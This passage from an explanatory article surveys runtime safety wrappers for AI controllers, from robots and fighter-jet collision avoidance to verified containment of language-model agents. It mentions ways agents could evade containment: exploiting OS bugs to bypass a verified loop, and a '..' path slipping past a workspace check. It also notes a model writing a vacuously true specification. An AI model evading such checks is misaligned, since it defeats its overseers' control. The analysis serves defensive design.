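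The researchers combined two fallback controllers to make the wrapper more permissive. The slower one can recover from a wider range of states, and the faster one usually recovers sooner. In the idealised simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the wrapper took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one fallback. But on the physical robot, the combination caused all three violations at a prediction time of 0.5 seconds. They happened when the wrapper switched directly to the faster controller.

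Sensor noise creates a similar trade-off. The wrapper fits a circle to nearby waypoints to estimate how sharply the path bends. Noise causes false alarms if the wrapper uses few waypoints, but if it uses many, it may underestimate a sharp bend and intervene too late. Jäger and colleagues used few in the idealised simulation and many on the real robot, where they accepted some risk of missing a bend.

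### When to give control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex architecture as one in which the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A single false alarm therefore shuts the AI out for the rest of the mission. Phan and colleagues let the AI resume control after a recovery and use the fallback's interventions to retrain it during operation.

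If the wrapper returns control at the same boundary where it intervened, a faulty controller may immediately cross the boundary again, so that control alternates rapidly between the wrapper and the controller. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means returning control only well inside the boundary, as the Sant'Anna pendulum's monitor did.

Jäger and colleagues return control to the AI once the robot is inside a small region around the path where its fallback controller is certain to converge. In Gazebo simulations, they tried requiring the robot to be 10% or 20% further inside by their measure, but this made no systematic difference. In their printed algorithm, the AI's first command after it regains control goes to the robot unchecked. That command applies for only 0.05 seconds, but the wrapper could easily check it too.

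If the learned controller is still faulty after the machine returns to a safe position, hysteresis makes the switching less frequent but doesn't end it. Cofer's taxiing system has a separate monitor that estimates whether the network's input resembles its training data, and whether the wrapper lifts a SLOW or HALT command depends on that estimate. A simpler option is to keep the fallback running after, say, three interventions within a minute until a human has checked the machine.

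Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to mix the two controllers' commands:

*u* = (1 − σ) *u*ₐᵢ + σ *u*fallback,

where σ rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches danger. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing safety filters are all-or-nothing. There is a good reason for this, because a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose the AI wants to pass an obstacle by turning left at 0.5 radians per second, and the fallback controller wants to turn right at the same rate. With σ = 0.5, the turns cancel out and the robot drives straight into the obstacle.

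### Does training with a wrapper teach the AI to rely on it?

If developers train a controller without its wrapper, the training doesn't include the interventions the wrapper will make in use. Training with the wrapper lets the controller adapt to them, but the controller may also learn to rely on the wrapper for safety.

Several studies found benefits from training a controller with its safety wrapper. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a controller for a drifting vehicle learned faster and earned more reward with the wrapper, which corrected it heavily early in training and much less later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game and uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. In *FAITH* (2026), performance dropped when the researchers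 stopped training the controller through the filter. The filters in the last two studies are themselves learned, so they lack the kind of proof that a verified wrapper has.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained with a safety filter can reach the best performance that the safety constraints allow. This addresses a common concern that filtering during training limits eventual performance. A filter that also forbids many safe actions would still reduce performance.

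The best evidence that learned controllers rely on their wrappers comes from *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). Hamilton and colleagues had tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe reinforcement learning methods and found that many were unfair. In some, the safe controllers started from easier positions, and in others the researchers had tuned only the new method. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these problems, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

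For their own study, the researchers trained 880 controllers on a pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft-docking task, then tested each one with the wrapper on and off. The table shows results for one training algorithm and one Simplex wrapper. Each row covers ten controllers, each tested 100 times. "Penalty" means the controller lost some reward whenever the wrapper intervened during training.

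| Task | Penalty | Success, wrapper on | Success, wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, controllers trained without a penalty depended heavily on the wrapper. The penalty reduced this dependence but lowered the success rate with the wrapper on. In three-dimensional docking, the penalty improved results with the wrapper on and off. Whether a controller became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training, so a second training run may not turn out like the first.

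Hamilton and colleagues got the best results overall by training without a wrapper and penalising safety violations. This is possible only where violations are harmless, as in a simulator. Among the wrappers, Simplex designs with a region defined in advance worked best. They intervene at the last moment, so the controller can explore more than it can with wrappers that make small corrections earlier.

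*Learning When to Act* (2026) contains evidence for both views. Its controllers decide what to do and how long to wait before the next update. Removing the wrapper and its penalty made them perform worse on all three test machines. On a cart balancing a pole, for example, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, so the controller had to communicate almost twice as often. But in a variant with a fixed waiting time, the wrapper overrode the pendulum's controller and used the fallback on 80.6% of steps.

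A wrapper's proof still holds when the controller depends on the wrapper, but the machine spends more time near its limits, where a sensor error or an inaccurate model is most likely to cause harm. Training the controller with the wrapper on and penalizing interventions is probably the best starting point when mistakes in training would be serious. Developers should then test the controller in simulation with the wrapper off, since a controller that has learned very little about safety can still have a high success rate with it on.

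### Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

The US Air Force has much more operational experience with a system that resembles a wrapper but overrides human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the base where the Air Force tested it, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

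Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* recounts that between 1992 and 2004, Air Force pilots flew working F-16s into the ground in 34 accidents, killing 24 people. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main command for fighters, reports that Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, made 1,670 recoveries in 103 development test flights without a failure. The Air Force introduced the system on its F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

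Counting saves involves judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counted as saves, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was sure of only one.

Auto GCAS shows that a very permissive switching rule can work in service with a simple recovery manoeuvre and no model of what the pilot is thinking. It works whether the pilot is distracted or unconscious. This result carries over to learned controllers, at least for hazards that are fixed and accurately mapped.

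Auto GCAS's success rate with human pilots doesn't carry over to learned controllers. Trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, so the system seldom has to act. A learned controller could make the same mistake in every aircraft that runs it, and could repeat it after each recovery. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* reports that in two saves in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. That is reasonable for a trusted human, but letting an untrusted AI override its wrapper would defeat the wrapper's purpose.

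### What tests add to a proof

A safety proof shows that a machine stays safe if certain assumptions hold, and tests provide evidence about those assumptions. Jäger and colleagues' proof remained valid when their robot left its path, but the tests showed that the proof's equations didn't describe the robot well enough.

Tests cover only the situations and controllers that the researchers tried, so they can't replace the proof. Even in those cases, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the tests can detect. If a wrapper fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the probability that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the highest failure rate at which a wrapper would still have a 5% chance of passing every trial.

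| Test without a failure | Trials | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues, learned controller on the robot | 3 runs | 63% |
| Jäger and colleagues, robot with a prediction time of 0.75 s | 70 interventions | 4.2% |
| Auto GCAS development tests | 1,670 recoveries | 0.18% |
| Jäger and colleagues, idealised simulation | 4,000 runs | 0.07% |

The lowest rate in the table comes from the simulation that predicted the real robot's behaviour least accurately, so a large number of trials is useful only if the trials resemble actual operation. Small samples also make comparisons difficult. On the physical robot, the wrapper failed in 3 of 129 interventions with a prediction time of 0.5 seconds and in none of 70 with 0.75 seconds. If the true failure rate were 3 in 129 for both, the chance of seeing no failures in 70 would be 19%. The much smaller deviations at 0.75 seconds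 are better evidence that the longer prediction time is safer.

A good controller rarely triggers interventions, so it does little to test its wrapper. Reversed steering and deliberately badly trained networks test the wrapper much more. Engineers can also test the assumptions by comparing each predicted position with the one the robot reaches. Jäger and colleagues' robot made 81,749 decisions on the circular paths but needed only 305 interventions, so this comparison would provide far more data than counting violations. It could also reveal an inaccurate model before the robot leaves its path.

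## What can still go wrong when every proof holds?

People can still get hurt when a wrapper satisfies every requirement its designers proved and the machine moves exactly as the model predicts. A sensor may miss a person, or the fallback action may cause the injury. The machine may also stop and remain where it blocks a fire engine.

### When the sensors are wrong

The safety controller on the strawberry robot provably responds within two time units of a detection. The detections come from a learned component, a YOLO network (a common type of neural network for finding objects in images) that processes depth camera images. If the network fails to detect a person, no detection event occurs and the deadline never starts, so the controller satisfies its specification without responding to the person.

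Adam and colleagues measured 94% classification accuracy in indoor laboratory tests, well above the 70% minimum they had set for their target safety level. The consequences of a wrong classification vary greatly, as the robot's rules show.

| Actual situation | Camera's report | Robot's response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained person, Green zone | Untrained, Green | Alarm, slow down | Unnecessary delay |
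| Untrained person, Red zone | Trained, Red | Light off, stop | None |
| Untrained person, Yellow zone | Trained, Yellow | Alarm, slow down | Light stays on near an untrained person |
| Anyone, Red zone | Nobody | None | Light stays on at close range |

Adam and colleagues don't report how the remaining 6% divides among such cases. A rough calculation still shows how sensing errors limit the overall guarantee. Let *q* be the probability that the camera misleads the controller during an encounter, and η the probability that the controller fails even though its inputs are correct. Then

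P(wrong response) ≤ *q* + η.

Suppose *q* is 6%, although accuracy on single pictures isn't the same as accuracy per encounter. Reducing η from 1% to 0.1% would lower the bound only from 7% to 6.1%, and even a perfect controller, with η = 0, would leave it at 6%, so further work on the controller's proof would achieve little. If errors in different encounters are independent, the chance of no errors in ten encounters is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. At the minimum accuracy of 70%, it would be about 3%.

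A minimum accuracy of 70% seems low for a safety function. Industrial standards grade such functions by how often they fail when needed, and the lowest grade, SIL 1, requires fewer than one failure in ten. A camera that is wrong 30% of the time can't meet this on its own. The threshold presumably relies on other factors in Adam and colleagues' risk model, such as how often people come near the robot and how aware of it they are. If someone enters the danger zone during one row change in 100, a 30% error rate gives 0.3 failures per 100 row changes, and a 6% rate gives 0.06. With pickers in every row at harvest time, both failure rates could be many times higher.

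The camera takes many pictures during an encounter, but their errors often have a common cause, such as low sun or a person crouching behind the plants. If the errors were independent, the chance of three wrong results in a row would be 0.06³, or about 0.02%. But if the network fails on every picture in 1% of encounters, no number of pictures can bring the error rate below 1%. Waiting for more pictures also delays the detection, and the proved deadline starts only when the detection arrives.

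The wrapper and the AI are even more likely to fail together when they share a sensor. In Safe-ROS, a program flattens the laser scanner's three-dimensional measurements into a two-dimensional scan, which both the planner and the safety agent use. If the flattening removes an overhanging pipe, the planner may choose a path into it, and the pipe will not trigger the agent to stop the robot. If the planner and the agent had separate sensors that each missed 6% of obstacles independently, both would miss only 0.36% of obstacles. With a shared sensor, both miss the same 6%, and the wrapper gives no protection against those misses.

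Engineers can give the wrapper two sensors of its own and have it stop the machine when either one reports a hazard. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless situations, independently of the other, the wrapper will stop the machine unnecessarily in 3.96% of them, about twice as often as with one sensor.

A wrong reading can make a verified wrapper increase the danger. Some Geiger counters read low, or zero, in very strong radiation. If the nuclear robot had such a counter and drove from a safe waypoint straight to an extremely radioactive one, its radiation monitor could classify the reading as Green. The proved assertion A4 would then require the wrapper to command full speed. A second detector of a different design could expose the error.

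An attacker who could alter the readings could produce this effect at will. A network's average accuracy gives no protection, because the attacker can look for inputs on which the network fails. The wrapper's proof covers an AI that an attacker has taken over, but only if the attacker can't also deceive the wrapper's sensors.

### Safe-visor and its probability limit

Some wrappers give a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes one for machines subject to random disturbances. A supervisor checks each command from the AI, and a safety advisor supplies a replacement when the supervisor rejects one. Unlike the fallback controller in the original Simplex architecture, which performs the same task as the untrusted controller but less well, the safety advisor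 only makes a violation as unlikely as possible.

The engineers choose η, the highest probability of a violation they will accept over a fixed period. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, extended the method to machines that face an opponent, for example another vehicle that may make the worst possible move. The design works as follows:

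1. Before operation, the engineers divide the machine's possible states into small cells to obtain a simplified model. They prove that at each step the model's output stays within a distance ε of the machine's with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Working backwards from the end of the period, they compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation from each cell if the advisor has control and the opponent does its worst.
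3. During operation, the supervisor rejects any command that could break the link between the machine and the model.
4. For every other command, it estimates the probability of a violation over the whole period and rejects the command if the estimate exceeds η.

The estimate has the form

1 − *C*₁*C*₂.

*C*₁ is a lower bound on the probability that no violation has occurred so far. *C*₂ is a lower bound on the probability of avoiding one from now on if the machine carries out this command and then follows the advisor. Suppose η is 1% and *C*₁ is 0.994. The supervisor accepts a command with *C*₂ = 0.997, which gives an estimated violation probability of 0.9%, and rejects one with *C*₂ = 0.995, which gives 1.1%. Risks taken earlier lower *C*₁, so later commands need a higher *C*₂ to be accepted. Zhong and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation never exceeds η, whatever the AI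 and the opponent do.

They tested the design on a quadrotor that had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle in each of two horizontal directions for one minute, with η set to 1% per direction. In 100,000 simulated runs with a controller that chose commands at random, the supervisor accepted about 70% of the commands and no run broke the half-metre limit, whereas every run without the wrapper broke it.

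On the physical aircraft, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of a learned controller's commands in one direction and 8% in the other, so nearly all the commands used came from the advisor. According to Zhong and colleagues, the controller performed worse there because its training model didn't match the real aircraft.

A limit of 1% applies to a single minute, so over 60 such minutes it guarantees only a 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55% chance of no violation in one direction. The method also requires a lot of computation for complicated machines, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

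The theorem assumes that the wrapper has an exact reading of the machine's full state. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system measured the aircraft's position and velocity. The opponent in the theorem can drive as dangerously as the vehicle allows, but it can't falsify a measurement, so on a farm the camera's error *q* would add to η.

### When the fallback causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging the woman, who was under the car, about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software so that its cars would remain stopped after such a collision.

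Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's cars didn't have this kind of verified wrapper, but a proof wouldn't necessarily have helped. If engineers had proved that the car always begins to pull over within a second of a side impact, the theorem would still have been true while the car dragged the pedestrian.

Benjumea and colleagues warn that when Safe-ROS stops a robot, the robot isn't necessarily in a safe state, particularly if it is near a hazard. They call for a fuller safety argument that defines which states are safe and how the robot recovers.

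The nuclear robot, for example, halts in Emergency Retrieval mode where the radiation exceeded the critical threshold. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe this mode in their discussion as "immediate withdrawal", but in their model the robot doesn't withdraw. Suppose it could get out of the strong radiation in 20 seconds, and a retrieval team needs two hours to reach it. By waiting, it would receive up to 7,200 / 20 = 360 times the dose it would receive by leaving, which might destroy its electronics. The team would also have to work in the radiation.

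Halting still has advantages. It needs no map or estimate of the robot's position, and it is easy to verify. A retreating robot could get lost or spread contamination.

The recoverable region depends on how the engineers define "safe", so calculating it isn't enough to choose a fallback. If their definition forbids only collisions, a robot parked in intense radiation counts as safe. They need to include the fallback's own hazards in the definition, and probably to provide more than one fallback.

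| Fallback | When it may cause harm | Condition to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | In traffic, strong radiation or an emergency exit | Stopping is acceptable at this position |
| Pull over | With a person under or beside the machine | The sensors cover the whole space it will move through |
| Retreat | With a wrong position estimate or a blocked route | The route just travelled is still clear |

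Each condition depends on further sensor readings, so the wrapper also needs a rule for when no condition holds. After possible contact with a person, the best rule for a ground vehicle is probably to stay still until a human has checked.

### Locking out the operator

In the Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes, the nuclear robot's wrapper ignores commands from both the navigator and the human operator. This prevents unsafe overrides by a remote operator, who may have outdated information or be too keen to finish the mission. While the lock-out lasts, an attacker who takes over the operator's connection can't use it to move the robot. The lock-out also keeps the proof simple, because if the operator could set any speed, the wrapper could guarantee a halt only until the first override.

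The operator may have information that the wrapper lacks. If a faulty detector produces one false Red reading, the robot halts for the rest of the mission and nobody can drive it out by remote control. Someone then has to go in and fetch it, even though the robot is used so that people don't have to go in. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that the nuclear regulators' principles call for ways for humans to intervene. Auto GCAS, the collision-avoidance system in fighter jets, lets pilots override it, although a pilot in the cockpit usually has a better view than a remote operator.

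The lock-out is hardest to justify in Caution. The robot continues to its next waypoint, possibly into stronger radiation, and an operator who notices this on another instrument can't stop it.

The rule would be better if it depended on the command as well as the sender. In Caution, the wrapper could accept a request to stop. In Emergency Retrieval, it could let the robot retreat slowly along the route just travelled, after two people have confirmed the command, and halt it again if the radiation rises. Engineers could model this retreat as a fourth mode. They would have to change A6, which blocks all operator inputs in the two restricted modes, and A7, which requires the robot to remain in Emergency Retrieval. They could then repeat the model checking.

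### Safety filters that bring a robot to a standstill

A machine can also get stuck in place while its software keeps running. Formally, this isn't a deadlock, because the software can always perform another event. Wrappers based on barrier functions are prone to this because the safe command closest to the requested one may be to stay still.

Suppose a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre stands at the origin of a map. A robot starts at (−3, 0), and its target is at (3, 0), directly behind the pillar. The robot can move in any direction, and its controller always requests a velocity equal to the difference between the target's position and its own. A suitable barrier function is

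*h* = *x*² + *y*² − 1,

which is positive outside the pillar and zero at its edge. As the robot approaches the edge at (−1, 0), the request approaches (4, 0), straight into the pillar. At the edge, the wrapper permits only velocities that don't point inwards, and the closest of these to (4, 0) is (0, 0). The robot therefore comes to rest against the pillar. The safety guarantee still holds because *h* never becomes negative.

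A small sideways push frees the robot, because the controller's request then has a component along the pillar's edge that carries the robot further around it. A long flat wall is worse, because the component along the wall brings the robot back to the point opposite the target after every push.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these "undesired equilibria" and gives an example without any obstacle. The machine can move freely within a convex region and its target is the origin, but the filter creates resting points at (3, 3) and (3.161, 2.123). A result in the paper implies that one of them attracts the machine from nearby. This couldn't happen if the controller always headed straight for the target, but a controller that follows a curved path can press the machine against the edge of the region. The paper also covers limit cycles, in which the machine repeats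 the same loop forever.

Engineers can look for such points in advance by solving for states in which the filtered velocity is zero. If they find any, they can change the barrier function or the controller. They can also add a rule that makes the robot move sideways along an obstacle whenever the filter cancels its forward motion. This rule can get the robot around a pillar, but in a dead end the robot may go back and forth indefinitely.

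If a rule makes velocity vary continuously with position and still leads to the target, it must leave at least one resting point around an obstacle. Some starting positions lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and at least one position between them leads to neither side. The robot has to choose a side and keep to it, even if the other side later looks slightly shorter.

A timer is a useful addition to all these methods. If the robot hasn't come closer to its target for, say, ten seconds, the software requests a new route. The wrapper still checks every command, so the safety proof still holds. A fallback that moves away from obstacles instead of stopping can also help, as it did for Beaudin and colleagues' robot arm.

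### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They sometimes also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

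Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its service. The first signals failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and responses slowed, so some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car counted as unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64, someone retrieved it. The total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it isn't a count of cars waiting at dark signals.

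Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative told the regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The city's emergency department described serious delays in reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the department's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

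Asking a human is a reasonable fallback when one car's controller can't decide what to do, but it can fail when hundreds of cars send requests at once. In an invented example, 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 7.5 minutes to reach the front. The stationary cars add to the congestion, which can cause further stops.

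A proof about a single car would miss this kind of failure, because each car may follow its rules correctly. To catch it, engineers would have to model the whole fleet and the remote staff, and assume that a power cut affects many cars at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly called the event an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars.

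Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and can now mark a region as having a power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region won't need to ask about dark signals. This removes the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check in unusual traffic and addresses only power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could also cause blockages in an earthquake, flood or fire.

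Someone also has to move the cars that remain stuck. At a later hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that they had relied too much on first responders to move them, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

These failures are part of a wider dispute about formal guarantees for AI. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols and that no model of the physical world is complete enough to turn them into strong guarantees about it. The paper mainly criticizes Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a safety specification and a model of the world. A safety wrapper with a proof about the machine's motion is a small version of this design.

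One of Dickson's examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal faults, but their result didn't cover the landing itself. He notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

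He also asks how anyone can know that a particular machine matches the one in the proof, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden change. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing expert, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly.

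Defining safety is a separate problem. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young proposes physically enforced limits that don't depend on software. For a robot, these might include a motor that can't exceed a certain speed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be useful without being complete or exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen. It can also include things that can't happen. For example, a model might bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The highway-car proof uses its limits on braking in the same way. A wrapper that relies on such a model will forbid some harmless actions.

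The reply adds a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a conservative fallback if they disagree. It limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as the control of electrical grids, and excludes chatbots. It accepts probabilistic guarantees, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. It suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to establish that the machine is the one in the proof. For a robot, this could confirm that the verified program is running, but not that the brakes are in good condition.

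The reply is convincing for narrow claims. But a limit on braking is a claim about the world, so engineers have to establish it by measurement. A model can also leave out something that happens in practice, as Jäger and colleagues' model left out wheel slip.

Monitoring can catch only some broken assumptions. A monitor can detect that a robot has slid further than predicted, but it can't detect a person whom no sensor registered. When it does find a broken assumption, the fallback has to act in conditions that the proof may not cover, so engineers need to leave a safety margin and test the fallback under those conditions.

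How much a proof can establish depends heavily on the wording of the claim. Engineers can prove in a model that "in this storage room, on a dry floor and below a set speed, the robot stops before it touches any fixed obstacle that its scanner registers", and they can measure or monitor most of these conditions. The claim that "the robot will not harm anyone" has no comparable list of conditions.

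The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help extend such claims. Both expected it to get better at writing proofs, and it has. Dickson argued that it wouldn't solve the harder problem of modelling the world until it was too late, while the reply predicts that AI assistants will help experts build models and find errors in them. For a robot, such an assistant could detect that a model leaves out wet floors, but someone would still have to measure how well the robot brakes on them.

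## Can the same method wrap a decision-maker built on a language model?

A wrapper's proof holds for any controller inside it, so the controller can be a language model. The method works well if designers can recognise a harmful command from its type, its arguments and a few recorded facts, but it fails if the harm depends on what a text means.

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and carries out that action. The action is usually a tool call, a request to run a program with specific arguments, such as *delete(path)* or *send_email(recipient, body)*. The wrapper checks each call before the agent executes it.

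The nuclear robot's wrapper deals with three speeds, but an email can contain any text, so a model checker can't list every possible call. The state is also harder to describe because an agent's next step may depend on its whole transcript, the record of all prompts, calls and results so far.

### Which rules a wrapper can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and payments. The table shows three rules for this assistant and a fourth that he uses to mark the limit of the method. (The amount is invented.)

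| Rule | What the wrapper needs | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no recipient more than €100 a day | A running total for each recipient and a trusted clock | yes |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | One recorded fact | yes |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | A list of recipients and a judgement about the text | only as reliably as the judgement |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation eventually | Knowledge of the future | no |

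The last rule is a liveness property. When the agent proposes a payment, the wrapper can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have complied. Ray proves that a wrapper that decides before each irreversible action and never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce only safety properties. Designers can avoid this limit by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

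### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow is a small framework for building agents. It contains the ordinary software around the model, including the loop that receives each action and carries it out. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified this loop in Dafny, the language that Benjumea and colleagues used for the Safe-ROS interceptor. They call a property "boundary-enforceable" if it refers only to actions, their arguments, the resulting external events and the recorded state. For PocketFlow they proved three such properties:

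- The agent reads only files inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a set number of steps.

In the Dafny code, the language model is a method with no body. Its declaration specifies only that it returns one of four kinds of action, so the proof has to hold for every action of those kinds, with any arguments. The proof can cover infinitely many file paths because Dafny checks it for an arbitrary path instead of trying paths one by one.

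The proof compares two state machines. One is an abstract specification in which only permitted events occur, and the other is a detailed model of PocketFlow's loop. Moon and Varshney define which states of the two machines correspond, then prove that:

1. The starting states correspond.
2. Whenever the detailed machine takes a step from a corresponding state, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching event, and the new states correspond again.
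3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

By induction, every run of the loop matches a permitted run of the specification, whatever actions the model outputs. If the model outputs a request for a file outside the workspace, the loop and the specification both take a step with no external effect.

The result doesn't depend on the model's ability, because a more capable model still has to choose from the same four kinds of action, and the proof covers every choice. This is only useful if the actions are narrow. Moon and Varshney warn that a general command shell would defeat the purpose, because an agent with permission to use one can do almost anything, and a more capable model could do more harm with it.

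Dafny also translates the verified loop into Python, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand. The guarantee still relies on the Dafny compiler, on the code that turns the model's text into an action, and on the agent being unable to bypass the loop. A capable model might bypass it by exploiting a bug in the operating system, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well.

The policy can also be wrong. The printed theorem requires only that each file path starts with the workspace's path. If this is a plain text comparison and the workspace is */work*, the path */work/../private/keys* would pass, even though the file is outside the workspace because ".." means "go up one folder". Developers would have to convert every path to its final form before checking it.

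Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs for two example agents. Dafny verified every path through both agents, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds each, but some of the verified properties were only trivially true. The second agent reads documents from an approved list, but the specification template had fields only for file reads and tool calls. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and the proof did not check document reads against the approved list. Three automatic quality checks did not detect the problem. The model did better without access to the code, because it then recorded document reads as tool calls. It would help to also check that each list in the specification can contain something.

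### Safety certificates from an agent's logs

Some tool calls are harmless alone but make a later call dangerous. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses an agent's logs to calculate which calls a wrapper should permit.

The method first replaces the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. In the file-system example, the facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has permission to write, has confirmation for the change, and has already made a destructive call. Four facts give at most 16 combinations, so the state is finite however long the transcript becomes. The agent can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt.

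The method makes four assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on the rest of the transcript.
- Harm is permanent.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever model calls them.

In each state *s*, the wrapper permits a set of actions *D*(*s*). A controller is admissible if it executes only permitted actions, so any language model becomes admissible once the wrapper controls its calls. The highest probability of harm within *k* further calls is

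*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over *a* in *D*(*s*) of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*),

where *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*. *V* is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after a halt. The calculation always picks the most dangerous permitted action, so the result is an upper bound for every admissible controller. Developers can replace the language model without repeating it.

Nobody knows *P* exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs and add a margin. For an action with *n* logged uses and *m* possible results, the margin is

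β = √( (2/*n*) ln((2ᵐ − 2)*R*/δ) ),

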